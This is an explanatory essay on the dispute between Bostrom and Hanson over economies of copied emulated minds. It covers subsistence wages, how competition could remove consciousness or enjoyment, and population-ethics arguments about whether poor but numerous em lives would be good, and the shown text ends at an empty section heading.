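# Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" and Hanson's defence of a subsistence economy of emulated minds

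## What emulated minds are and why copying them drives wages to subsistence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long based at Oxford, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, both think that if human brains could run as software, their owners or employers could copy them as easily as files. Competition among the copies would then push most of them down to a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of staying in existence. The two disagree about how good this world would be. Bostrom worries that competition might eliminate enjoyment from the economy, and later consciousness, since neither necessarily makes a worker more productive. Hanson expects the early form of this world to hold vast numbers of people who are poor, busy and on the whole glad to be alive, and he wants readers to study it before they reject it.

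In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a rich and technologically brilliant world containing nobody whose welfare matters, and called it "an uninhabited society". He reused the passage in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and added the line "A Disneyland without children", now the best-known phrase in the dispute. People often quote the book as saying "with no children", but that wording is a later variant.

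### What an em is

An em (short for "brain emulation", and called an "upload" in older texts) is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In the procedure Bostrom sketches, technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Image-processing software then builds a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each. A computer simulates the mapped network, using a model of how each kind of element responds to its inputs.

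Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulating a mind to porting software to a new machine. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without understanding what the program does. Similarly, emulation would require a good model of synapses and cells, but very little theory of how thinking works. Some people will doubt that such a model feels anything. Hanson replied that it must at least act as if it does, because it acts like the original, and the argument about wages depends only on how it acts.

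The most important economic difference between an em and a flesh-and-blood person is that an em can be copied. A copy starts life as an adult with the original's memories and skills, so nobody has to raise or train it; Bostrom thought a population of uploads could double in days or less. An em can also run at different speeds. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimated that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. At a thousand times human speed, an em would live through a subjective year in under nine hours. An em needs no body to work in virtual reality, but it can also steer a robot from a distance or occupy a physical body scaled to its speed, about a millimetre tall for an em running a thousand times faster than a human. Stored backups would protect it from accidental death,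 if it can pay for the storage and for new hardware.

### How copying sets the wage

Human wages stay above subsistence partly because a new person takes at least fifteen years to grow up, so a firm that wants more labour has to bid for people who already exist. Copying removes that delay. Suppose an em accountant earns $5,000 a year and costs $100 a year to run. Starting a second one yields a gain of $4,900 a year, whether the em itself, an employer or a lender does it. The second accountant competes with the first, and pay falls slightly. Pay still exceeds the running cost, so somebody starts a third. Copying stops only when pay has fallen to the running cost, which for an em consists mainly of hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson expects hardware rental to cost about as much as energy and cooling combined.

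Hanson's 1994 example is an uploaded contract lawyer with no particular wish for company. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its earnings would cover some minimum standard. If expected wages are high enough, a copy that starts with no money can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its fees. She will go on accepting such offers until lawyers' pay falls to her minimum. Even if most uploaded lawyers refused on principle, a few who accepted would be enough to bring the wage down to the lowest level any of them would take, and a large share of the profession would end up as copies of the same lawyer.

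The lawyer's minimum may be well above the cost of electricity. Hanson distinguished the subsistence limit from a limit set by values, which is reached when nobody capable thinks another copy is worth making. He did not expect the values limit to hold for long, because the few people willing to live on very little are the ones who multiply. In *The Age of Em*, he roughly estimated that once developers have scanned about 1,000 people to compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages should be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

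The figures in this example are illustrative and come from neither Bostrom nor Hanson. Suppose an em costs $100 a year to run, and the yearly wage is $10,000 divided by the square root of the number of ems, counted in millions.

| Number of ems | Yearly wage | Surplus over running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 100 million | $1,000 | $900 |
| 2.5 billion | $200 | $100 |
| 10 billion | $100 | $0 |

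Copying stops at 10 billion ems. If better chips then halve the running cost to $50, the old wage leaves a surplus again, and copying resumes until there are 40 billion ems earning $50 each. Total pay has doubled from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, but every em is still at subsistence. Stronger demand for labour has a similar effect. If the $10,000 in the formula doubles while the cost stays at $100, the population again rises from 10 billion to 40 billion and the wage doesn't change.

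A monopolist who controlled every em would stop copying at the 2.5 billion row, where total profit is largest and wages are twice the running cost. Hanson also suggested that some families of copies might decide centrally how many of themselves to create. But such a cartel lasts only while no outsider with similar skills undercuts it, so he assumed there would be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages high.

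The economy's total income rises even though wages are low. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom as saying that capital ends up with all of this income, whereas Hanson predicts that the share going to wages will increase. Most of the difference is a matter of accounting, since Bostrom counts machine workers as capital and Hanson counts their pay as wages. In both accounts, biological humans earn almost nothing from work and depend on what they own.

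### Why both treat present wealth as an exception

Economists call an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, when its population grows until average income falls to about subsistence. Ems would make an economy Malthusian quickly, but Bostrom and Hanson both argue that unrestricted reproduction eventually does so even without ems.

Bostrom argues that an unchecked population would outgrow its resources even if humanity colonised space in every direction at the speed of light. The territory within reach would be a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, while the population would grow exponentially. Between the thousandth and two-thousandth years of expansion, the available resources would grow eightfold, but a population doubling once a century would grow 1,024-fold. For the same reason, Bostrom thought that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income, with no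 limit on copying, would very quickly go bankrupt however fast the economy grew.

Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, reached the same conclusion with a calculation. If income doubles only once a century, a million years contain 10,000 doublings, which multiply income by about 10^3000. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to yield some 10^2930 times the income of the whole present world. This is a convincing argument that growth must slow at some point, but it does not establish when. At one doubling a century, income would take about 23,000 years to reach one present-day world economy per atom, and human reproduction may change a good deal in that time.

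Income per head has risen over the last two centuries even as population grew, which seems to contradict this argument. Bostrom attributes the rise to two limits on population growth. Human desires evolved for an older environment, so people want sex and a few children but feel little urge to donate to sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime", a brief spell in which wealth has grown faster than population and has cushioned people from the consequences of behaviour that does not help them multiply. Copying would remove both limits, because an em that wants copies can have them immediately, and the copies inherit that desire.

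Bostrom and Hanson both cite the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women bore nine children on average. Bostrom treats them as a sign of the direction of change, because culture already affects who reproduces. Bostrom (2009) wrote that if social and economic conditions froze in their present state, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated." Hanson, who also cites the Hmong and the Mormons, uses these groups to answer the objection that rich societies have fewer children. Average fertility doesn't matter, he argues, if some minority keeps growing faster than the economy. The arithmetic supports him, since a group that multiplies 4.5-fold each generation, starting at one millionth the size of a stationary population, overtakes it in under ten generations.

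The example is weaker than the arithmetic. Bostrom's figure of nine children goes back to a 1953 study, and the argument depends on a way of life surviving unchanged, with few defectors, for far longer than any sect has existed. This weakness in the case about biological humans is less serious for ems, because a copy starts out with exactly the values of its original.

### Possible ways out

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose comments Bostrom acknowledged in the 2004 paper, replied to Hanson's posts with a list. Wei Dai, in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, named six ways in which average living standards might stay above subsistence:

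- a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, limits population everywhere;
- strong defences let individual nations or communities limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out;
- nations that spend too much on raising people and too little on machines lose power, and so learn to restrain births;
- economic growth turns out to have no physical limit;
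- ideas that divert people from having children keep outrunning the genes that resist them;
- disease, war or some other disaster regularly thins the population.

Hanson answered several of these in the comments. He wrote that secure borders might keep the median income high in nations that limit births without keeping the global median high. He also said that people can spread ideas through their children as well as instead of having children. He conceded that he could not prove a limit on economic value per atom and was offering a best estimate from present physics. When someone proposed sending the surplus population into newly created universes, he replied that creating a universe is much easier than moving 10^70 creatures into it.

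Copying changes which items on the list could keep incomes above subsistence. Disasters would have to strike almost continuously to hold down a population that can double in days. Anti-natal ideas would have to win over every lineage of ems, because a single lineage that kept copying itself would fill the available hardware. A singleton would work almost by definition, though whether it is desirable is a separate question. Strong defence could still protect rich enclaves in a poor world.

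In reply to Wei Dai, Hanson said that his prediction was about median income, not the average. If one individual held half the world's income and everyone else lived at subsistence, the median would be a subsistence income and the average would be about twice that. That individual could do a lot with the money, such as preserving much of wild nature.

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, gave the better-known reply on similar grounds. Writing on Econlib in September 2009, he accepted the long-run argument for biological humans but denied that it condemns any particular person to subsistence. A family that wants few children can invest the savings in land and capital, which gain value as population rises. Its descendants become a shrinking fraction of humanity, but they stay rich and need not die out. On his reading, "subsistence" means only that children have become so expensive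 that the average person can support just two. Anyone willing to forgo a child could buy an enormous amount of entertainment instead.

This seems right for biological humans with savings, provided the growing majority leaves their property alone, which one of Caplan's readers doubted. But in the copying model, an em earns only enough to cover its running cost, and each new copy repays the loan that funded it, so an em that declines to copy itself has no extra money to invest. Caplan's escape is open to those who own capital when copying begins, meaning humans and perhaps the earliest ems.

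### How fast the economy would grow

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles about once a month, or 4,096-fold in a year. He bases this rate partly on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. Existing 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days; if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. He also extrapolates from history. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

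Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, called this the book's "single craziest claim". He listed bottlenecks: zoning, regulation, natural resources, and any crucial task that ems do badly and slow humans must do for them. He dismissed the historical argument as far too weak to support a claim that starts with a probability near zero, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, replied that standard growth models allow far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold.

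Caplan has the stronger argument about the exact number. Two past jumps are a thin basis for predicting the size of a third, and a printer that copies itself still needs raw materials, electricity and a permit. But slow growth would not keep wages above subsistence. Suppose chip shortages cap the population in the earlier illustration at one billion ems. The wage is then about $316, more than three times the old running cost. Any number of further copies would compete for the hardware, bidding up its rent until the chip owners collect the whole difference and the ems are left at subsistence.

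### Whether ems would come first

Hanson's scenario depends on AI being hard to develop, a condition he stated in a 1994 section heading, "If A.I. Is Hard". *The Age of Em* assumes more precisely that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human level. In a talk about the book, Hanson said he based this on asking researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities, without noticeable acceleration. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries.

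By the end of 2026 the order looks reversed. AI models not built from brain scans do expert-level work in mathematics and programming, and the estimate of centuries now looks much too long. Emulation has progressed much more slowly. Zanichelli, Schons, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody had yet recorded any organism's entire brain at single-neuron resolution. They think faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, is plausible within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars.

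Emulating a person is a much larger task. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly, 70 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human. They set budget thresholds of $1 billion for mapping a whole mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. Even the mouse figure assumes that costs fall steeply. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $7 to 21 billion just to have people proofread a mouse map. A working model also requires data on how each cell behaves, and the ability to record neural activity is falling further behind the ability to trace wiring. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, says human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

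The wage mechanism does not depend on whether uploads or human-level AI comes first. Bostrom applied it to both, since either could multiply almost at once. But Hanson's detailed picture of em society depends heavily on uploads coming first, because he derives the workers' habits and motives from those of the people who were scanned. He wrote in 1994 that human-level AI at a competitive hardware cost would end the upload era, and that he found it particularly hard to project beyond that point.

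## How competition could remove consciousness and enjoyment

Bostrom worries about what competition could do to the minds that earn low wages, since low wages alone would not leave the world uninhabited. When pay barely covers running costs, an agent whose mind costs less to run can undercut others doing the same work, and its mind might cost less because it lacks something valuable. Bostrom described two versions of this outcome in his 2004 paper. In "The Mindless Outsourcers" consciousness disappears, and in "All-Work-And-No-Fun" workers stay conscious but lose everything they do for its own sake.

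Bostrom offered both as possibilities, and said there was no strong reason for or against treating them as the default course of events. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that because evolution has led from unconscious cells to language and reason, it will continue to produce good things. He replied that past progress may have been luck. If life had died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, before any observers evolved who could reflect on their past, observers on the remaining planets would still see a long record of progress, so the record does not show that progress was likely. He added that even if progress was inevitable until now, it could stop.

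### From outsourced arithmetic to an empty economy

The outsourcing scenario begins with uploads who copy themselves freely. Neuroscientists gradually learn to isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect them to faculties from other uploads. The connected faculties may at first need training to work together. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and are therefore more productive, which gives other suppliers a reason to adopt the standard. An upload can then pay a firm, which Bostrom calls Arithmetic-Modules Inc., to do its arithmetic. Eventually it can hire an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs better than it could itself.

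Uploads who keep their own faculties rather than outsource them may enjoy using them, but they use more resources for the same result, and they eventually disappear if resources keep flowing to more efficient competitors. The survivors might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or entities as complex as a human mind but organised quite differently. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which people value only for what they do for human beings, because people don't think a corporation feels anything beyond what its members feel. An economy made up entirely of such entities would contain no one who could benefit from it.

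Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans. He considers his uninhabited society a catastrophe because none of its machines is conscious. In a later interview with Coda Story, he said that a fully automated Disneyland would need no human staff but would still need children to enjoy it.

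The chain could break when modules start to trade. A mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case standard parts would be nearly useless. Bostrom refers readers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a firm does a job itself when arranging to buy it would cost more. Similarly, whole minds would remain competitive if explaining a problem to an outside module took almost as much thought as solving it. Bostrom accepts that this may happen but sees no compelling reason to be confident that it will.

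### All work and no fun

The second scenario does not require trade in modules. People's inclination to spend time on humour, friendship, games and art was adaptive for their ancestors, but it might not be adaptive for an em. The fittest worker might do nothing but repetitive, high-intensity work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Such workers could be fully conscious, but Bostrom would still call their world radically impoverished.

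In the passage of *Superintelligence* headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom asks whether ems would at least enjoy their work. He notes that people surveyed around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. He thinks this is poor evidence about ems, because their owners could adjust their moods directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. An em's happiness would then depend on which mood is most productive. The em economy could be "quite paradisiacal" if that mood is joyful eagerness, but worse than any past poverty if it is an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

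Pleasant surroundings would cost ems almost nothing, since rendering a virtual mountaintop palace takes little computing power. A commenter under the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18* argued that ems who care about comfort would still lose out to ems who are indifferent to it and give all their attention to the job. Another replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. This seems right, but it shows only that competition would permit luxury, not that the worker would enjoy it.

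### Whether art could survive as advertising

Human beings sang and joked in the Pleistocene, when life was hard, so these habits presumably helped them survive or reproduce. One explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals of fitness. Only a fit peacock can grow an extravagant tail, and a person with energy to spare for music shows a similar kind of fitness. If future agents also need to advertise their qualities, play, art or even consciousness might survive for that reason.

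Bostrom cannot rule out that worthwhile forms of display would survive among emulated minds (ems), but he raises three objections. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, whereas ems reproduce by copying. Advanced agents could also prove their qualities using fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a Rolex, and an auditing firm could check an em's record, test it in a simulated environment or inspect its code. Finally, the displays that survive need not be worth anything. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

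Of the three, auditing most weakens the hopeful view, because it would make display unnecessary even among agents who still need to win over customers and allies. This assumes that an auditor can detect the relevant quality. It may be impossible to read loyalty or creativity from an em's file, which is a map of billions of neurons, but an auditor could run a copy through staged situations without understanding the map.

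Bostrom also suggests that people may be more cheerful than efficiency requires, because a good mood once signalled health and social standing. If ems can show their health and standing in other ways, an owner who wants only output has a reason to make them less cheerful.

### Whether efficient thinking needs consciousness

The outsourcing scenario leads to an economy with no conscious beings only if the most efficient minds are unconscious. Evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness, or something that comes with it, was useful to them. Bostrom answers that human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurology, which prevent us from copying a brain module or sending rich signals between parts of different brains.

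Whether outsourcing would remove consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. A mind built from rented modules might still need to broadcast information this way, so consciousness could survive outsourcing as long as broadcasting works better than sending each request to one supplier. Proponents of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, and that a conventional computer has almost no consciousness, whatever software it runs. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubted that running the right program would be enough, arguing that consciousness may depend on being a living organism.

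If consciousness requires life or special hardware, competition could not remove it from ems on ordinary computers, because they would never have had it. Caplan comes close to this position in his short assessment on Econlib, where he asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious at all. He still finds Hanson's scenario attractive, because he expects biological humans to own the economy and live very well on it. As long as those humans kept their property, there would still be conscious beings to enjoy the wealth.

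Experiments have not yet decided between the theories. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested the two theories' competing predictions by recording brain activity in 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both. Bostrom still looks right not to be confident either way. Current AI models do expert-level work. Nobody has established that they aren't conscious, but if they aren't, a great deal of valuable thinking can go on without consciousness.

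### How easily minds come apart

A market in modules also requires somebody who can separate them at a reasonable cost. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange from June 2016, Hanson compared the brain to decades-old financial software of which only the machine code survives. Even with dozens of such programs to study, he argued, a programmer would struggle to extract one clean, general version. Rafal Smigrodzki disagreed, saying that brains are more orderly. He argued that a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb, so the brain must have divisions that engineers can use. Hanson replied that this one case did not show that brains are more modular than most software.

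Tom West, a reader of Caplan's blog, proposed the simpler operation of cutting out self-awareness and keeping the intellect. Hanson replied in the comments that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that one can remove while the rest keeps working. West agreed that this was true today, but could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without first understanding its components far better.

Hanson's caution is reasonable for the first ems, since emulation requires little theory of how a mind works. It becomes less convincing with time, because researchers could test a change on thousands of copies and restore the failures from backup. Bostrom's conclusion also does not depend on taking ems apart. He added in *Superintelligence* that engineers might build efficient artificial minds from scratch, perhaps with an explicit list of goals in place of anything like pleasure and pain. Since AI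 is already far ahead of emulation, this route now looks more likely than a market in parts of ems.

### How fast the inefficient would lose

The remaining premise is that selection is strong enough and lasts long enough. Selection would be severe for an em that lives on its wages. If listening to music for an hour a day reduces its output by five per cent, it earns five per cent less than it needs to pay for its hardware. Only an em with capital could cover the shortfall, and selection acts more slowly on owners of capital.

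Suppose eudaemonic agents (Bostrom's term for beings that keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake) own half of all wealth. Suppose also that everyone else's wealth doubles each month, the growth rate Hanson assumes. If the eudaemonic agents spend a little on enjoyment and their wealth grows by 98 per cent a month, their share falls from 50 to 44 per cent in two years. If they spend more and it grows by 80 per cent a month, their share falls to 7 per cent, although they end up over a million times richer than they began.

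Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". In the usual biological sense, the eudaemonic agents lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out. In the other sense, they survive, perhaps without falling in number, but own a shrinking share of the world. Bostrom doubts that they could defend their property forever. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because their rivals would use up matter and energy that might have supported worthwhile lives, including resources in space that nobody owns yet. Someone who cares mainly about the survivors could reasonably find this second outcome tolerable.

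### The 2016 argument about altered and docile ems

Hanson's *The Age of Em* moved the dispute from remote descendants to the first generation of ems. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had argued in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that Malthusian competition among minds able to edit themselves and each other would remove everything unproductive, including love and hobbies. In his 2016 review of the book on Slate Star Codex, he drew on the philosopher Nick Land to describe where he thought this competition would end.

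Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Later, its shareholders are banks that lend in order to grow, and its customers are other automated firms that need batteries for their trucks. When every company has changed in this way, the result is an ascended economy, which keeps growing even though it no longer serves any person. Alexander later conceded that companies start out by selling to people, and that an economy detached from human demand would probably arise only by accident.

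Alexander regards ems as an early stage of this process. Hanson allows that ems might use mental adjustments to suppress sexual desire, and Alexander points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does so. An employer could apply a stimulant to selected regions of an em's brain without bodily side effects, and might also control its reward centre. Such an em would never want to think about anything except its task. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of these workers and an ascended economy, and isn't sure what it would mean to call them conscious. This goes too far, because people who take stimulants are still conscious. His examples support the loss of leisure and variety much better than the loss of experience.

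Caplan expects a similar result from selection alone. In his Econlib critique, he asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people available, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He also expects ems to be slaves. In a rejoinder, he argued that terror motivates even complex work when the worker cannot quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that many traits that look like waste help people to work. Breaks raise productivity, apparently not just by improving motivation. *The Age of Em* cites estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores about 1 per cent a minute, so a worker needs roughly a tenth of the day for breaks. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build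 relationships, which love and sex can help with. Since such traits helped people's ancestors to compete, Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again.

Hanson replied to Caplan in *Caplan on Age of Em* that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today and still resemble them. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people alive today. Hanson added that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. Caplan answered that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to leave.

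Caplan first estimated that at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's *The Age of Em* were wrong. At Hanson's request, he then checked five random pages and lowered the figure to 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements in 19 usable claims, or 63 per cent, and traced half of them to Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. He added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that Caplan had cited no research to the contrary.

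Hanson has the better evidence here, but all of it concerns people whose minds nobody can edit or copy. Curious and sociable workers may well do best within the normal human range. That is weak evidence about workers whose curiosity an employer can switch on for an hour and then off again.

### Groups that sacrifice their members

Copying also weakens the argument about breaks. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that an employer could save an em at its daily peak, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. For work that takes less than about an hour, he thought this might multiply output severalfold. Each copy would remember being rested, but the employer would have to provide that rest only once. Breaks would still be useful in jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated memory, such as writing a book.

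Most people would resist deletion, so Shulman expects selection to favour superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could try a new training method on thousands of copies, keep the best as a template and delete the rest. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid other ems for hardware.

Some people already have the necessary attitudes. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functional duplicate elsewhere. Selfish ems might arrive at the same result. An em that cares equally about two future copies of itself does best by making them care about each other, so it has a motive to train them in loyalty.

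Bostrom took up the argument in *Superintelligence*, but added that ems' willingness to delete themselves is more valuable to employers where the law forbids deleting ems against their will than where it permits this. Under such a ban, employers whose ems are unwilling must keep paying for obsolete workers.

Shulman links superorganisms to an uninhabited society only indirectly, through experiments on minds, since members of a superorganism could be conscious and even happy. A group that falls slightly behind may no longer cover its costs, so it has to adopt any change to its minds that raises output, even one that risks insanity or a shift in values. Enough such changes could produce a population in which earlier generations would see nothing of worth.

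### Early ems and what comes after them

Hanson defends an em era that he expects to last "a year or two" of calendar time. He says he can tell readers little about what happens afterwards, and his reply to Alexander offered no "long term assurances". Bostrom also expects the era of human-like ems to be very brief. He thinks pleasure and consciousness could disappear in the longer run, as artificial minds take over from ems. His only claim about the early ems is that nobody knows how happy they would be. Bostrom's worst case could therefore follow even if Hanson is right about the em era.

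Alexander and Caplan disagree with Hanson even about those two years. The era's shortness helps Hanson less than it seems to. Only 24 monthly doublings fit into two years, leaving little time for rich but slightly inefficient agents to dwindle, but a researcher running at a thousand times human speed would live through 2,000 years in the same period. Hanson's picture holds only if evolved minds remain hard to improve on after centuries of research by experts who can experiment on copies of themselves.

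Hanson and Bostrom differ mainly in emphasis. Hanson studies the period he thinks he can predict, while Bostrom studies the later one, when a mistake could be permanent. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson criticised the belief that competition robustly tends to "devolve into hell" unless something like strong moral feeling holds it back. Bostrom's argument rests only on the weaker claim that nobody is entitled to assume the opposite.

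## Whether a vast population of poor, hard-working ems would be a good outcome

Suppose Hanson is right about the year or two he tries to predict, and the ems alive then are conscious and feel much as people do. Most would earn barely enough to exist and would work hard for at least half their waking hours. Hanson thinks most of these lives would still be worth living, and he gives their large number as a reason to hesitate before trying to prevent the em era.

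### Hanson's case for em lives

Em poverty would lack most of what makes human poverty miserable. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes workers who spend their days in spectacular virtual surroundings, without intense hunger, cold, grime, illness or pain. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of the book suggested that they could equally be called rich people with high living expenses. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson adds that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone is poor, because it no longer marks a person as low in status.

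Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, with the drive of Olympic medallists or heads of state. He writes that they "love their jobs." An em would typically remember agreeing to its task before being copied. Hanson thinks this would make ems more grateful to exist than people are now.

Hanson then appeals to history. He counts roughly 50 to 100 billion births between the start of farming and 1750, and about 20 billion since. Nearly all the earlier people lived close to subsistence, so anyone who thinks such a life is not worth living must say the same of most human lives so far. Hanson thinks calling those lives "horrific hells" is an exaggeration, though he grants that it is good to be rich.

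Hanson had argued this in a 2009 blog post, *Poor Folks Do Smile*. He returned to it in *Lift Up Your Eyes*, writing that poor lives usually hold plenty of joy, even if less than rich ones. He suspected that some readers needed to see this for themselves, and recommended a documentary about Haitians who rejoice despite the devastation around them. He also listed the world's five happiest nations, with Nigeria first and Mexico second.

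A film made to show joy is weak evidence about the average life, and surveys give a less cheerful picture. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses surveys to argue that poor people do not share the romantic view of life on very little, and that people in poorer countries are less satisfied with their living standards. Hanson can accept this, because a person may be dissatisfied with a life that is still well worth having. The surveys also leave out the children who died, whose deaths were a large part of what made past poverty terrible. Ems would avoid this harm because each copy starts out as an adult. But poor farmers usually had children, which ems might not, and no landlord could adjust a farmer's mood, as someone might adjust an em's.

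Caplan says the historical comparison would comfort nobody. In his example, a middle-class American parent whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would feel worse on hearing that almost every animal has lived that way. But that child could have been middle-class, whereas unless someone limits copying, most ems could exist only at subsistence or not at all. So we can't use the parent's disappointment to judge whether ems' lives are worth creating.

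### Adding up the lives

The number of ems matters most on the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, however many people share it. In the invented figures below, a welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| World | Population | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich humans | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion |
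| Poor but contented ems | 10 trillion | 5 | 50 trillion |
| Slightly unhappy ems | 10 trillion | −1 | −10 trillion |
| Contented ems with a miserable tenth | 10 trillion | 5 for nine in ten, −20 for the rest | 25 trillion |

On the total view, the contented ems' world is more than sixty times as good as the rich humans' world. It would still be better if each em's welfare fell from 5 to 0.1. But if welfare fell to −1, the em world would be a catastrophe because its population is so large. A supporter of the total view therefore needs to know whether the average em life is above or below zero, and a small error about that could reverse their judgement about which world is better.

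On the average view, an outcome is better the higher its average welfare, so the em world, with an average of 5, is far worse than the human one, with an average of 80. Many people's first reaction to Hanson's scenario probably reflects something like this view. But the average view also has strange consequences. If everybody in a world lived in agony at −50, adding people at −40 would count as an improvement. And if contented ems were added to the world of rich humans without harming them, the average would drop from 80 to about 5, so the change would count as a disaster even though it was bad for nobody.

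The philosopher Derek Parfit identified the best-known difficulty for the total view, which he called the repugnant conclusion. However happy a population is, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living has a greater total. Hanson's forecast is milder than Parfit's case, because he expects em lives to be well worth living, and the figure of 5 is arbitrary. The more serious problem is that in the last row of the table a trillion ems live in misery, yet on the total view that world is still about thirty times as good as the rich humans' world. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such trade-offs as more relevant to real decisions than the repugnant conclusion, which need not involve any suffering. That seems right for ems, since a population of trillions would almost certainly include some very bad lives.

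Hanson does not commit to the total view. In the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*, he writes that whether the scenario is good depends on the criteria used. He cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to judge possible futures for 2050. Participants cared mainly about how warm, honest and caring future people would be, and very little about population, pleasure, poverty or freedom. Ems would do rather well by this standard if Hanson is right that they would be more honest, agreeable and cooperative than people today. But he suspects that people give such answers partly to show respect for moral norms, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the answers.

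A life worth continuing may not have been worth starting. If an em would rather keep running than be deleted, that shows only that its life is worth continuing. Mogensen reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers think human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting, and that David Benatar concludes it would be better if there were no more people. This argument counts against creating ems, but just as much against having children now.

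### Whether an em's life would be worth living

Bostrom left open whether the most productive mood would be joy or anxiety. *Superintelligence 18* lists two hopeful considerations from chapter 11 of his book: employers would probably select people who like to work, and ems would be free of some present sources of unhappiness, such as injury.

Asking the ems whether their lives are good would not settle the matter, because copied memories can misrepresent how ems spend most of their time. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes an em that takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although 99.9 per cent of the ems are at work at any moment. If the day off is worth 50 units of welfare and each copy's working day is worth −1, the day's total is −950, even though every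 copy would recall a wonderful life.

This weakens one of Hanson's main arguments. He supports his claim that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em" by saying that most of them remember much recent leisure and a long history of success. Such memories may well cheer them up while they work, which would be a benefit. But if a thousand ems remember a holiday that one em enjoyed, the holiday still happened only once. How the work itself feels matters most, and Hanson's better evidence that it would feel good is that employers would choose people who enjoy it.

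#### Voluntary slavery

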